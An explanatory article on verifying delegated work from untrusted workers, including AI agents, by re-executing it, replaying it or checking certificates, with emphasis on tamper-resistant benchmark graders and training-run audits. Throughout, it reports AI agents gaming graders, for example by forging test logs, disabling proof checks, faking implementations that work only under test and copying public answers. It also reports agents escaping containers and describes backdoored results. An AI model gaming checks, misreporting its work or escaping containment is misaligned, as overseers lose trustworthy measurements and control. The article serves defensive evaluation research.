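# Verifying a delegated result by re-running it in a trusted environment: what the check establishes and what it misses

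## What does it mean to check a delegated result by re-running it?

Re-running a delegated result is a way for a delegator, the party that assigned the task, to decide whether to accept work from a worker it does not trust. The worker may be a contractor, a rented cloud service or an AI agent (a language model that carries out multi-step work with software tools). The result is whatever the worker hands back, such as a program, a patch, a trained model, a dataset, a proof or an answer. The delegator runs the result in a trusted domain, meaning the machines, software and people that the delegator controls and relies on for the check. The delegator then compares what happens with a validation specification, the written criteria for acceptance: inputs, required outputs, tolerances, measures and thresholds.

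Programming contests have judged submissions by running them for decades, and companies run a test suite on a contractor's code before they merge it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, observes that AI agents now write code faster than people can review it. A delegator who cannot read all of the code has a strong reason to run it instead.

### Why the check can cost less than the work

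Delegators mostly hand out work because someone else can do it more cheaply. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) gives the example of a graduate student with a large genome analysis, who can rent a hundred computers for twelve hours for under $200 instead of buying them for half a day's work. But the student cannot see inside the provider's data centre, where a misconfiguration, corrupted storage or a malicious operator could spoil the answer. Repeating the whole analysis at home to check it would cancel the saving.

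Delegating a task and checking the result is therefore worthwhile only when checking takes much less work than doing the task. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples where it does and where it doesn't. A Sudoku takes many trials to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims take far more work to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. More usefully, Wei observes that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is trivial, and with enough test cases one can judge a program quickly without reading it. The delegator prepares the tests once and can then score as many candidate programs as workers send.

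A layperson can quickly check that photographs upload and appear on a website like Instagram, but can't tell by clicking around whether the site leaks passwords. Wei's further claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site works properly is therefore too generous. A quick check takes less effort in large part because it covers less.

### Three checks that share one name

People use "re-running" for at least three procedures, and a pass means something different in each. Re-execution means running the delivered result in the trusted environment and measuring what it does. Replay means repeating the computation that the worker says produced the result and comparing the outcomes. Re-checking a proof or certificate means using a small trusted program to test whether evidence supplied by the worker is valid, without running the result.

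Suppose a worker delivers a program for compressing files. To re-execute it, the delegator compresses some files with it and restores them. To replay the work, the delegator follows the worker's account of how they built the program (such as the source code and compiler settings, or the data and random seeds behind a trained component) and checks whether the same steps produce the same program. A proof would be a formal argument, with each line checkable by machine, that restoring a compressed file always returns the original.

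*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the scoring of AI agents. One module reruns the task's grader on the agent's saved output and compares the new verdict with the recorded score. The grader is the trusted component that holds the expected answers and issues the verdict. A separate module repeats the agent's run.

Certificates are the least familiar of these, and a small example helps. Philipp works with solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a set of logical conditions. When the answer is yes, the solver can print the assignment and anyone can plug it in. When the answer is no there is nothing to look at, and a wrong "no" may be a security analysis that reports no attack path where one exists. So the solver writes out its reasoning. Suppose the conditions are

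1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

The certificate adds two steps. Step 5 asserts x and cites conditions 1 and 2: if x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and then condition 2 would fail. Step 6 asserts a contradiction and cites 5, 3 and 4: x is true, so condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 fails. The checker only follows these citations and does no searching, so it is small enough for someone to prove it correct. This precaution is useful in practice because Philipp reports soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

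A valid proof still covers only the statement it proves. In *Automation and Validation*, John D. Cook says he thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by an error in the proof software. While working for Amazon's drone program, he examined formally verified collision-avoidance software. Its guarantee applied to two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which would hardly need collision avoidance.

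Most of the questions that follow are about re-execution, from how to set up the run to what a passing score establishes. The section "What does repeating the worker's whole computation add?" covers replay, and "Which further checks catch malice, and what do they cost?" returns to proofs.

### The acceptance rule

The compression program, delivered by an AI agent, can serve as the running example. The validation specification requires that 1,000 files survive compression and decompression unchanged, that the compressed files together not exceed a stated size, and that the whole run finish within a stated time. The files are hidden tests, meaning that the agent never sees them.

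In general terms, let $R(x, y)$ be a relation that holds when $y$ is an acceptable output for the input $x$. It is a relation and not a function because one input may have many acceptable outputs. Let $D = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$ be the test set and $P$ the delivered program. The score is the share of test inputs on which $P$ gives an acceptable output,

$$s_D(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[R(x_i, P(x_i))\big],$$

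where the bracket counts 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it does not. The delegator accepts $P$ if $s_D(P) \ge t$, for a threshold $t$ fixed beforehand.

For the compressor, $x$ is a file, and $y$ is a pair consisting of the compressed version and the file restored from it. $R$ holds when the restored file equals $x$ byte for byte. The delegator separately checks the limits on total size and time over the whole run. The threshold $t$ has to be 1 because a backup tool must restore every file correctly. At $t = 0.99$, the delegator would accept a program that ruined ten of the 1,000 files.

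Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, describe a real contest with nearly the same rule. It used eight public files and eight withheld until the final evaluation. For every entry, a script compressed and decompressed each file, then compared SHA-256 fingerprints of the original and the reconstruction. In practice, such a fingerprint changes if even one byte does. A match scored 1 and a mismatch 0. The rule above averages these scores, but the organisers multiplied them, so one failed file made the whole set fail, as it would under the rule above with a threshold of 1. They capped memory at 8 GB and the decompressor at 1,024 kB. Without the second cap, a worker could store the public files in the decompressor and "compress" them to almost nothing. The organisers evaluated 117 valid compressors.

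### What a pass entitles the delegator to conclude

A pass supports one sentence: this frozen result, in this environment, on these inputs, met these criteria. Each part of it is a restriction.

The result needs to be frozen before it is checked because the worker may keep changing it. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments in which AI agents rebuild software from its running interface, the evaluators end all of the agent's processes at handoff and freeze its files. If an isolation check fails, they void the run instead of taking points off. A public thread about the Hutter Prize, a standing contest to compress one fixed file of a billion bytes, shows a milder problem that can arise without a fixed version. In *Hutter Prize Entry "STARLIT" Open For Comments* (2021), a reader ran the code that was in the entry's repository at the time and measured a total of 115,345,088 bytes,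 larger than the entry's documentation stated. He traced the gap to a quoted figure that left out parts of the self-extracting archive, and asked for the actual size of the latest submitted entry. Another participant, Matt Mahoney, tested the May 31 submission and found that it met the conditions of the prize. Both findings may well have been correct, since one was about the code in the repository and the other about the May 31 submission.

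The environment also matters. Running time depends on the machine and varies between runs even on the same machine, so Ribeiro and colleagues ran each command three times and kept the median.

Computer scientists have long checked whether a program is correct on a particular input instead of verifying the whole program. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) traces this approach to work by Blum and Kannan and others in the mid-1980s. Someone who restores every archive right after making it and compares the result with the original is doing the same thing. They learn whether the program handled that file correctly, but not whether it will handle the next one correctly.

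The criteria are whatever the delegator wrote down. Philipp carefully defines what certification means in his own system. A certified property holds for the input as the trusted parser reads it, relative to the frozen specification, but only if a published list of trusted components works as it should. He attaches no claim to a verdict of "not certified". Freezing the specification stops the AI agents from quietly weakening it, within limits he measures, but he notes that people can also freeze a wrong one.

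Readers of a passing report tend to infer more than the re-run establishes. Most often they conclude that the program always works, but the delegator tried only 1,000 files of all sizes, and there are $2^{8000}$ different files of exactly 1,000 bytes. Walfish and Blumberg say that spot checks in general rely on wrong outputs being relatively frequent, and a worker with something to hide will make them rare. Showing that the program works everywhere would require running it on other machines and operating systems, and with the clock set to other dates. Showing that it is safe would require measuring what it did besides produce the scored output. A run of the finished program also contains little evidence about whether the worker made it honestly.

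These gaps matter most when the result is malicious, meaning it was built or chosen to harm the delegator regardless of how well it scores. Three malicious versions of the compressor would pass the check.

- One corrupts any file that carries a mark of the worker's choosing and treats all others correctly. This is a backdoor, planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present ("Can testing find a fault that was hidden on purpose?").
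- Another compresses everything perfectly and also sends copies of the data to an outside address, a side effect that the score does not cover ("What harm can a fully correct result do?").
- The last uses the fact that many different compressed files restore to the same original. It picks among them so that the choice itself spells out information for someone who knows the code, which again is a matter for "What harm can a fully correct result do?".

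The formula shows that the three versions pass the check for different reasons. The version with the mark violates $R$, but not on any file in $D$, so a test set that happened to include a file on which it fails would have caught it. The other two can satisfy $R$ on every file, so a grader that checks only $R$, size and time would not catch them however many test files it used.

### Where re-execution stands among the ways of verifying

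*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents and people, sorts verification into four kinds: direct inspection of the outcome, audit by a trusted third party, cryptographic proof, and agreement among several parties. Re-running a task is a form of direct inspection, which the paper considers feasible when the delegator has the capability, tools and authority to evaluate the outcome, and when the outcome is transparent, available and not prohibitively complex. Its example is code that comes with test cases.

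A delegator who lacks the expertise or access to check a result can pay an auditor, but must then trust the auditor. Cryptographic proof requires less trust. The worker provides a short proof, which the delegator can check quickly, that a specific program ran correctly on a given input and produced a certain output. Walfish and Blumberg explain why this takes heavy mathematics. The obvious evidence would be a transcript of every step, but reading it takes as much work as doing the computation. The worker therefore encodes the transcript in a longer form that lets the delegator detect errors by checking a few randomly chosen places. Tomašev and colleagues credit such proofs with mathematical certainty, but that certainty covers only whether the program ran as written. If a compressor contains a backdoor, the proof that it ran correctly will still be valid.

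When a result is checked by agreement among parties, several agents work on the same question and the reward goes to those who give the majority answer. Walfish and Blumberg object that replicated computation assumes uncorrelated failures, while cloud platforms often run the same hardware and software. Their objection applies here too, and agents built on the same language model may have even more in common. Tomašev and colleagues themselves list dependence on a few underlying models among the threats to a market of agents.

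Their main practical advice, which they call contract-first decomposition, applies earlier, when the delegator divides up the work. The delegator hands out a task only if its outcome can be checked precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every piece can be verified with an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) take this to mean deciding in advance how completion will be demonstrated. Their paper, *DelegateEval*, is a proposal for evaluating agent platforms and has no results yet.

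"Make our backups cheaper" fails the test as it stands, but it can be split into three parts. A person should decide which files to keep, the compressor can be tested on 1,000 files, and the staff can rehearse the restore procedure. Splitting adds work because someone must write and check a contract for each part, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, low-stakes tasks this overhead may exceed the value of the work. They don't dwell here on the risk that two parts that each pass may do harm together, so the assembled system also needs to be checked.

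The advice does not remove the malicious versions either, though it helps with some of them. The framework's own list of threats includes a worker who completes the task successfully but plants a backdoor in what it delivers. Tomašev and colleagues want the final specification to set resource boundaries as well as pairs of inputs and outputs. If a delegator adds "no network traffic" to the compressor's specification and measures it, a program that tries to copy data out during the check will fail. The corrupted file is harder to deal with, because the specification already required files to come back unchanged.

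## How is the re-run set up so that the worker cannot decide its own score?

A score helps the delegator only if it records what the result did. That depends on who controls the machine where the tests run, the tools the tests call, and the log the grader reads. Most of the evidence comes from coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of programming tasks for comparing AI agents. Anyone who runs one is in the delegator's position.

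In many benchmarks, the tests run on the same machine the agent has been working on. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, describe how this can go wrong in a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent replaces the machine's download utility. When the test script later uses that utility to set up its test runner, it gets a doctored runner that reports success whether or not the agent has solved the task. To prevent such tampering, they built SplitBench, a framework that keeps the expected answers and the verdict out of the agent's reach.

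### Moving the result to a clean machine

In one SplitBench task, an agent must extend ABS, a small scripting language, to let programs slice a string with a step. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` takes every second letter, so it must return `"ace"`. The agent works on the source code of the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS scripts. It can try any number of expressions, but these trial runs don't count towards the verdict.

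When the agent has finished, the delegator freezes the result by shutting down the whole working environment, background processes included.

The delegator then captures the result, taking files only from the places where the task said the work should be. SplitBench compares every file in those directories with the original and lists the ones that changed, with a fingerprint of each and a limit on their number and total size. For the ABS task, it takes the interpreter's source code but leaves out the test files and the build cache, so a test that the agent rewrote to expect the wrong answer is not copied. The doctored download utility is also left out because it is outside the directories that SplitBench copies, and a made-up log saved outside them would be left out too. The capture program has to read files that the agent controls, so SplitBench treats it as possibly compromised too. The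 program has no network connection and executes nothing from the agent's workspace, and trusted code outside it checks the list it returns.

Choosing which files to copy to the clean machine can be difficult. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, copied too much in one task and too little in another. In a task about repairing an astronomy library, they first copied the whole application folder, so tests written by the agent could replace the genuine ones. In the other task, a narrowed list of files worked for all 11 honest solutions on record but left out a file that a new honest solution needed.

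The captured files then go onto a clean baseline, a fresh copy of the environment as it was before the agent started. This copy has none of the changes the agent made elsewhere on its machine.

### Why a clean machine is not enough

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports, applies the agent's patch in a fresh container (a walled-off software environment that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel), restores the official test files and runs them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) got past these safeguards by adding a nine-line configuration file to the patch. The test framework loads this kind of file automatically, and SWE-bench doesn't remove extra files added by the patch when it restores the official tests. The file changes each test's outcome to "passed" as the framework records it, so the log is false even though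 the genuine tests ran in a clean environment.

The delegator has to run the result to test it, and the running code has much the same access as the tests beside it. Scanning for suspicious configuration files would stop this one attack but miss others. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small trusted program, the kernel, then checks. An agent submitted source code that switched off the kernel check, followed by an invalid proof. The paper calls the program that runs the tests and awards the score the verifier. It rebuilt the project from scratch in an isolated environment, as it should, and still awarded the submission a full score.

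Wang and colleagues found the SWE-bench flaw by hand, then built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for similar flaws and turn them into working attacks. In a May 2026 study, they ran it on ten popular benchmarks. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks, and it reported 219 distinct flaws in eight classes. These results measure what a determined attacker could achieve, not how often ordinary agents cheat. Many of the 219 flaws affect only one task each, while a single design flaw can make every task in a benchmark exploitable.

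Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, and the original attacks almost stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, it found new attacks, and only four of the patches cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to design. They say the benchmarks that stayed secure already had strong isolation and read outputs in a structured form, and that patching the code can't add these features where the agent and the evaluator share an environment.

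### Keeping the verdict outside

SplitBench assumes that the result controls the machine it runs on, so it never puts the expected answers on that machine. They stay with the grader, which runs in a separate process outside the test environment.

In the original ABS test, one file held the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, the expected value `"ace"` and the comparison between them. SplitBench keeps the expected values and the comparison in the grader, which releases only the expressions. A small program called an adapter runs them through the modified interpreter and returns the output without checking it. The grader then compares each returned value with the expected one, so a claim that "all tests passed" has no effect on the score. If the result takes over the adapter, it can return any string, but to pass it must still return `"ace"` for this expression and `"fedcba"` for `"abcdef"[::-1]`,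 and it receives the expressions only when the test begins. Where the original tests use random inputs, the grader generates them from a secret seed, so reading the grader's code does not reveal them.

Houlamy and colleagues argue that, for a well-tested task, producing the right outputs under these conditions means solving the task. Their own attack results show how heavily this argument depends on the task being well tested.

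The agent also must not have access to the answers while it works. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the project's version history.

During the test the environment has no network connection, so the result can't send the inputs to an accomplice or look up the answers. It must return a single record in a fixed format, with a size limit on every field. The grader labels each record itself, so a good answer to one test can't be counted for another. A crash, a timeout or a malformed record counts as a failure. Only a fault in the delegator's own infrastructure voids the attempt, and a voided attempt does not count as a pass.

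SplitBench destroys the environment after each test and starts the next test from a new copy, so code run in one test cannot tamper with the next. For example, another Terminal-Bench task asks for a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python side first, and it can overwrite the compiled C program with one that just prints the expected answer.

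This separation matters even more for the compressor from the previous section, because the correct output of decompression is the file that went into compression. If both halves run in the same environment, the compressor can hide a copy of each file on the disk and output a few meaningless bytes as the "compressed" version. The decompressor then returns the hidden copy, so every file comes back unchanged and the compression ratio looks very high. The delegator should run the decompressor in a new environment that receives only the compressed file, and should measure the size of that file itself. DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software-engineering tasks, has the same flaw in a task that asks for code to save a geographical index and load it again. The tests do both within one running program, and an attacker passed by "saving" a pointer to the index that was still in memory.

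### Testing SplitBench

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180 of the 202. Fourteen of the others did not fit the design, for example because the result was a running service or the task set a speed target. The remaining eight failed for practical reasons such as their size. AI agents did the converting, at a median cost of about $10 per task. One agent rewrote the grading and a second looked for ways to break it. The second agent found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67 of them, which suggests that this kind of separation is easy to get wrong.

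A more secure grader must still accept honest work. To test whether SplitBench does, two agents (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol) attempted the tasks honestly, and SplitBench and the benchmark's own "native" grader scored the same files. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In twelve of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed or added test files, which the native grader ran and SplitBench ignored. In another five, the tests had crashed and the native grader counted them as passed. The last involved a program whose parts did not always run in the same order. Seven further attempts are missing from the comparison because two conversions wrongly rejected files that contained symbolic links. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the agreement only to 98.2%. Grading outside the agent's environment therefore made little difference to the scores of honest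 attempts on these tasks, though the agreement does not show that either grader judges the tasks correctly.

The converting agents also prepared 429 attacks on the grading, tailored to each task. The native graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. The native graders' result is more informative, because SplitBench's was guaranteed. Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion to the study only if it rejected all of its prepared attacks.

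In a later, harder test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each of the 180 tasks without solving it, once with a description of SplitBench's design and once with the task's grading code as well. It never had the expected answers. The model's safety restrictions stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. Of the 168 attempts it completed with the grading code, 42 passed.

| How the attempt passed | Design description only | Grading code as well | Total |
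|---|---|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 14 | 33 | 47 |
| The answers were already public | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| The implementation was faked | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The conversion contained a mistake | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All passes** | **22** | **42** | **64** |
| **Completed attempts** | **139** | **168** | **307** |

The zero in the SplitBench row is somewhat reassuring, but the test was limited. The instructions barred the attacker from breaking out of its container, attacking the network controls or giving itself extra privileges, partly because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. The attacker also made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge.

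Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 passes and affect 34 tasks. One task asks for the number of tokens (the units of text that language models process) in a dataset, and the test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker wrote a file containing every number below ten million. The native graders also accepted 40 of these 47 results and rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack. SplitBench deliberately keeps the original tests, so it has the same gaps. The section "How much does a passing score establish?" covers how auditors find weak tests and how steady scores are over repeated runs.

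The twelve passes with public answers are mostly a problem for published benchmarks. The attacker recalled the answers from training or found them online, which it could not have done with hidden, unpublished tests. The two conversion mistakes were simpler. One conversion did not grade the server the task asked for, and in the other a comment in the grading code gave away the answer. The reviewing agent approved both, although Houlamy and colleagues think a careful human reader would have noticed the mistakes.

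The faked implementations passed by giving the grader correct values without doing the job. In one task, the attacker had to add rolling-window statistics to a data library called narwhals. It passed the calls on to pandas, another library that already has them. A delegator who only wanted the right numbers might not mind. In another task, the attacker had to make a library reject header values containing line breaks, which are a security risk. It left the library unchanged and replaced a function in the adapter, so that the test run checked for line breaks and reported a rejection. Anyone who deployed this library would still have the vulnerability. This is close to a backdoor in reverse, because the good behaviour appears only under test ("Can testing find a fault that was hidden on purpose?").

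In the third faked implementation, for a networking task, the attacker's code stopped the tests from running and wrote the whole returned record itself. This was possible because the attacker could work out the expected outcomes, such as "error" or "call blocked", from the task and the grading code. Keeping answers secret protects a test only when the answers are hard to guess. The native graders rejected all three fakes, but only because the attacker had written them for SplitBench's adapter. Houlamy and colleagues think an attack aimed at the native test program would be easier, since code running there can report a pass without producing any correct values.

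SplitBench exempts only regression tests from its own rule. These tests check that the agent has not broken existing features. Most DeepSWE tasks come with them, sometimes thousands, and rewriting them all was impractical. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the grader therefore accepts the original test program's report of whether they passed. A malicious result could forge that report, though it would still have to produce correct values for the new feature. A delegator worried about sabotage to existing features should not rely on those regression results.

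### What a separate verifier achieves on its own

Most delegators will not build something like SplitBench. A simpler precaution is to run the verifier in its own clean environment, even if the tests and the result still run there together.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much a separate verifier environment helps. Their annotators confirmed attacks on 178 task packages from three benchmarks. They assessed whether each of six common protective measures would have made the attacks impossible on its own, and sorted the weaknesses into seven "integrity dimensions". A separate verifier environment would have blocked the attacks on 82–95% of the exposed packages in four of these dimensions: the agent seeing protected information, altering protected files, adding undeclared files to the test, and supplying its own score. No other measure came close. Blocking network access would have stopped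 the attacks on only 2%, because nearly all of them were local.

Two of the dimensions did not improve under any of the six measures. One is failing open, where a crash or a missing output counts as success. The other is whether the accepted evidence means what the benchmark's designers intended. In one task, the agent had to work out which records belonged to the same customer. It downloaded the hidden labels from a public repository and submitted groups copied from them. The submitted file had the right format and contents and arrived by the permitted route, so the verifier could not tell from the file that the agent had copied it.

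These percentages come from attacks that had already happened. Agents facing a separate verifier would presumably try something else, and Zeng and colleagues tested this. They moved the verifier for each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks to its own environment, then ran a loop of attack and repair. One AI agent read the verifier's code and looked for ways to pass without doing the task. When it succeeded, another agent patched the verifier or narrowed the list of files transferred to the verifier's environment. A patch was kept only if a review found that it had not weakened the checks, known honest solutions still passed, and a fresh agent could still solve the task. The whole loop used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the ones that attacked the finished verifiers.

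When the strongest of those attackers, Claude Opus 5, could read each verifier's code, it succeeded in 99.3% of its attempts on the original tasks, 96.1% after the verifier moved to its own environment, and 63.1% after up to 15 rounds of repair. Without the code or any hints, the rates were 69.9%, 30.1% and 12.1%. Separation alone therefore helps much only against an agent that does not know how the delegator will grade it. Honest success fell only slightly over the whole process, from 93.1% to 91.2%.

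The astronomy task shows why so many rounds were necessary. After the agents stopped the submitted tests from reaching the verifier, the attacker disabled a comparison function in a library that the genuine tests used. The agents then gave the verifier its own comparison function, and the attacker overwrote it during the test run. Later attacks made up answers for the known test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early. The final version withstood all three of Opus 5's attempts. But even after these repairs, the verifier still ran alongside the attacker's code.

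The 63% in this study and the 25% in SplitBench (42 of 168) are not directly comparable. Zeng's attackers could read the verifier's code, including any answers written into it, while SplitBench's could not see the expected values. The attacking models and tasks also differed. Even so, Houlamy and colleagues point to a difference that probably matters, which is that Zeng's verifier still works out its verdict on the machine where the agent's code runs.

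### Speed needs a trusted clock

An outside grader can check a returned value like `"ace"` because it has the right answer, but it has nothing to compare a running time with. If the test environment reports that a program took 0.3 seconds, code that controls the environment could have changed the number or the clock. This is why the four Terminal-Bench tasks with speed targets could not move to SplitBench.

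To measure speed, the delegator has to time the program from outside it, starting the clock when it releases the input and stopping it when the complete output arrives. The input must be new to the program, which could otherwise have prepared the answer in advance. The measured time includes starting up and moving data, so the time limit has to allow for both, and repeated runs like those in the compression contest become more useful. For the compressor, the delegator would time each file from outside and compare the restored version with the original before accepting the time.

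Zeng and colleagues tried something similar on 53 tasks from KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors. They separated the verifier and moved the timing out of the submitted program's process. Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 93.1% to 3.1% when it didn't have the verifier's code, but was still 92.5% when it did. After the repair rounds, the two rates were 0% and 81.1%. Timing the program from outside blocks the easy attacks, but an attacker who knows the rest of the checking code can look for a weakness there.

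Checking the answers matters as much as the clock. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes programs for graphics processors, and claimed they ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary versions. Outside analysts could not reproduce the speed-ups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, credits a Twitter user who examined some of the programs. According to an update to *Hackster*'s article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A program that skips the calculation can be very fast even when the clock is accurate.

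### How unearned passes distort a measurement

A delegator who accepts one forged result has one bad program, but when someone uses scores to estimate how capable a worker is, a few forged passes can change the whole estimate.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The estimate then depended on what to do with those attempts. R&D World gives the figures:

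- 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, which is its usual rule;
- over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success;
- 71 hours if it threw those attempts out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly, when it might have done some of them. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Throwing the attempts out loses data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. These included several of the long tasks, which best show where a capable model's limit lies. All three rules also depend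 on detecting the cheating. If the grader prevents forged passes, the delegator does not have to choose between them.

### What the result can do to the trusted domain

Re-execution risks more than a wrong score, because it runs an untrusted worker's program on the delegator's own equipment. That program may be written to do something other than influence the score.

Sometimes the delegator runs the worker's code without realising it. A trained model looks like a large file of numbers, but some common file formats can also contain instructions that the computer carries out as it opens the file. Zheng and colleagues' annotators repeatedly found verifiers that opened an agent's file in a way that could run the agent's code during the evaluation. If the grader opens such a file, the worker's code runs in the same place as the expected answers. The delegator should load the model in the untrusted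 test environment and bring back only its outputs, or insist on a format that can hold only numbers.

The outputs can do damage too. In one early SplitBench conversion, the grader allocated memory based on a number in the result, so a huge number could have used up all the memory on the host machine. The reviewing agent caught this, and Houlamy and colleagues then put a memory limit on every grader. They note that automatic judges in programming competitions have long faced similar attacks, such as submissions that fill the disk.

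Finally, the isolation may fail. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists a since-patched flaw in widely used container software that let a specially made container reach the host machine's files. It also cites a benchmark in which capable AI models found and exploited known kinds of container weakness. Virtual machines isolate more strongly because each has its own operating-system kernel, but researchers have found bugs in virtual machines too.

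In July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's incident report, as Houlamy and colleagues summarise it, the agents got past the network controls through flaws in a package server that they had permission to use. They also exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the machine running it. This happened while they were searching for material related to their tasks, not during a re-run of finished results, but a re-run often depends on the same kind of container.

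SplitBench assumes that code cannot escape its containers. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that a kernel exploit that allowed an escape would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up. The grader and the expected answers are also on the same host as the containers. When more is at stake than a benchmark score, a delegator can put the grader on a different physical machine from the one that runs the results, and keep passwords and private data off the machine that runs them.

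## What does repeating the worker's whole computation add?

An outside grader shows the delegator how a result performed in the tests, but not how the worker made it. Suppose the compressor uses a small trained model to predict the next byte of a file, because predictable bytes take less space to store. The agent delivers this model as several million numbers that nobody can read, and says it trained the model on a public collection of text. The delegator can check this claim by repeating the training and seeing whether it gives the same numbers.

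If repeating the training run produces the same weights, the delegator no longer has to interpret them. The weights follow from the training program and the training text, where people have a better chance of finding problems. Repeating the run can also expose a worker who charged for a month of training but did only two weeks.

### How a replay works

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples and adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to reduce it. To repeat this, the delegator needs a detailed record. Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check for trained models in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They require snapshots of the weights (checkpoints), a list of the examples used at each step, signatures of those examples, and settings such as the model's architecture.

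Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, save more than the weights in each checkpoint. They include the state of the random number generator, the position in the data, and the running averages that the training program carries over from earlier steps. Without these, an honest repetition could take a different course. Their procedure has five stages:

1. Before training, both sides fix the starting model, the data and the settings.
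2. The worker trains the model, makes a cryptographic fingerprint of the record of every step, and saves a complete checkpoint every few steps.
3. At the end, the worker seals the record by handing over the fingerprints, so it can't change anything later without the delegator noticing.
4. Only then does the delegator draw a random sample of steps.
5. For each step drawn, the worker supplies the last checkpoint before it and the batches that followed. The delegator compares them with the sealed fingerprints, loads the checkpoint in the trusted domain, repeats the training up to the chosen step and compares the outcome with the record.

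The delegator has to wait until the worker's results are sealed before drawing at random which steps to check, because a worker who knew the steps in advance could do those honestly and make up the rest.

Xia and colleagues tried this on a language model with seven billion weights, which they trained for 100 further steps. They planted three faults: a false error figure at step 19, a false report at step 35 of how much the weights had changed, and a skipped update at step 51. The checking program drew ten steps. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, step 35, where the recorded change was zero but the replay produced a change of about 0.085. It also rejected steps 19 and 51 in separate checks aimed at them.

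The random check repeated 34 steps before it stopped. It took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself, so sampling doesn't save much time on a run this short.

### Faithfulness and uniqueness

A matching replay shows that the declared work produces the claimed result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this property faithfulness. Showing that the worker did the declared work requires a second property, which they call uniqueness. A record is unique if nobody could in practice have produced a faithful one without running the declared work.

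Their example of the difference is a "training" program that reads finished weights hidden in its data and copies them into the model. When the delegator re-runs the program, it copies the same weights, and every checkpoint matches. The record is accurate, but the worker could have got those weights from anywhere, including a training run on data it did not want to disclose.

Baker and colleagues collect constraints that make such records harder to fake:

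- The starting weights and the order of the data must be verifiably random, which defeats any trick that needs a carefully arranged sequence of examples.
- The training program must have the usual structure, with separate functions for measuring the error, computing the adjustment and applying it. The delegator runs each function in isolation, so the program can't simply overwrite the weights.
- Each checkpoint should have partly memorised the examples it has just seen, as models in real training do.

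They also point out that looking for a hidden branch in the training program is easier here than in general, because the delegator only has to know that the branch did not activate during the recorded run. Someone who wants to use a program has to know that no hidden branch will ever activate.

Even so, they call the approach heuristic and say it is unclear which constraints would be enough. Random ordering also fails when a model generates its own training data as it goes, which is common in reinforcement learning.

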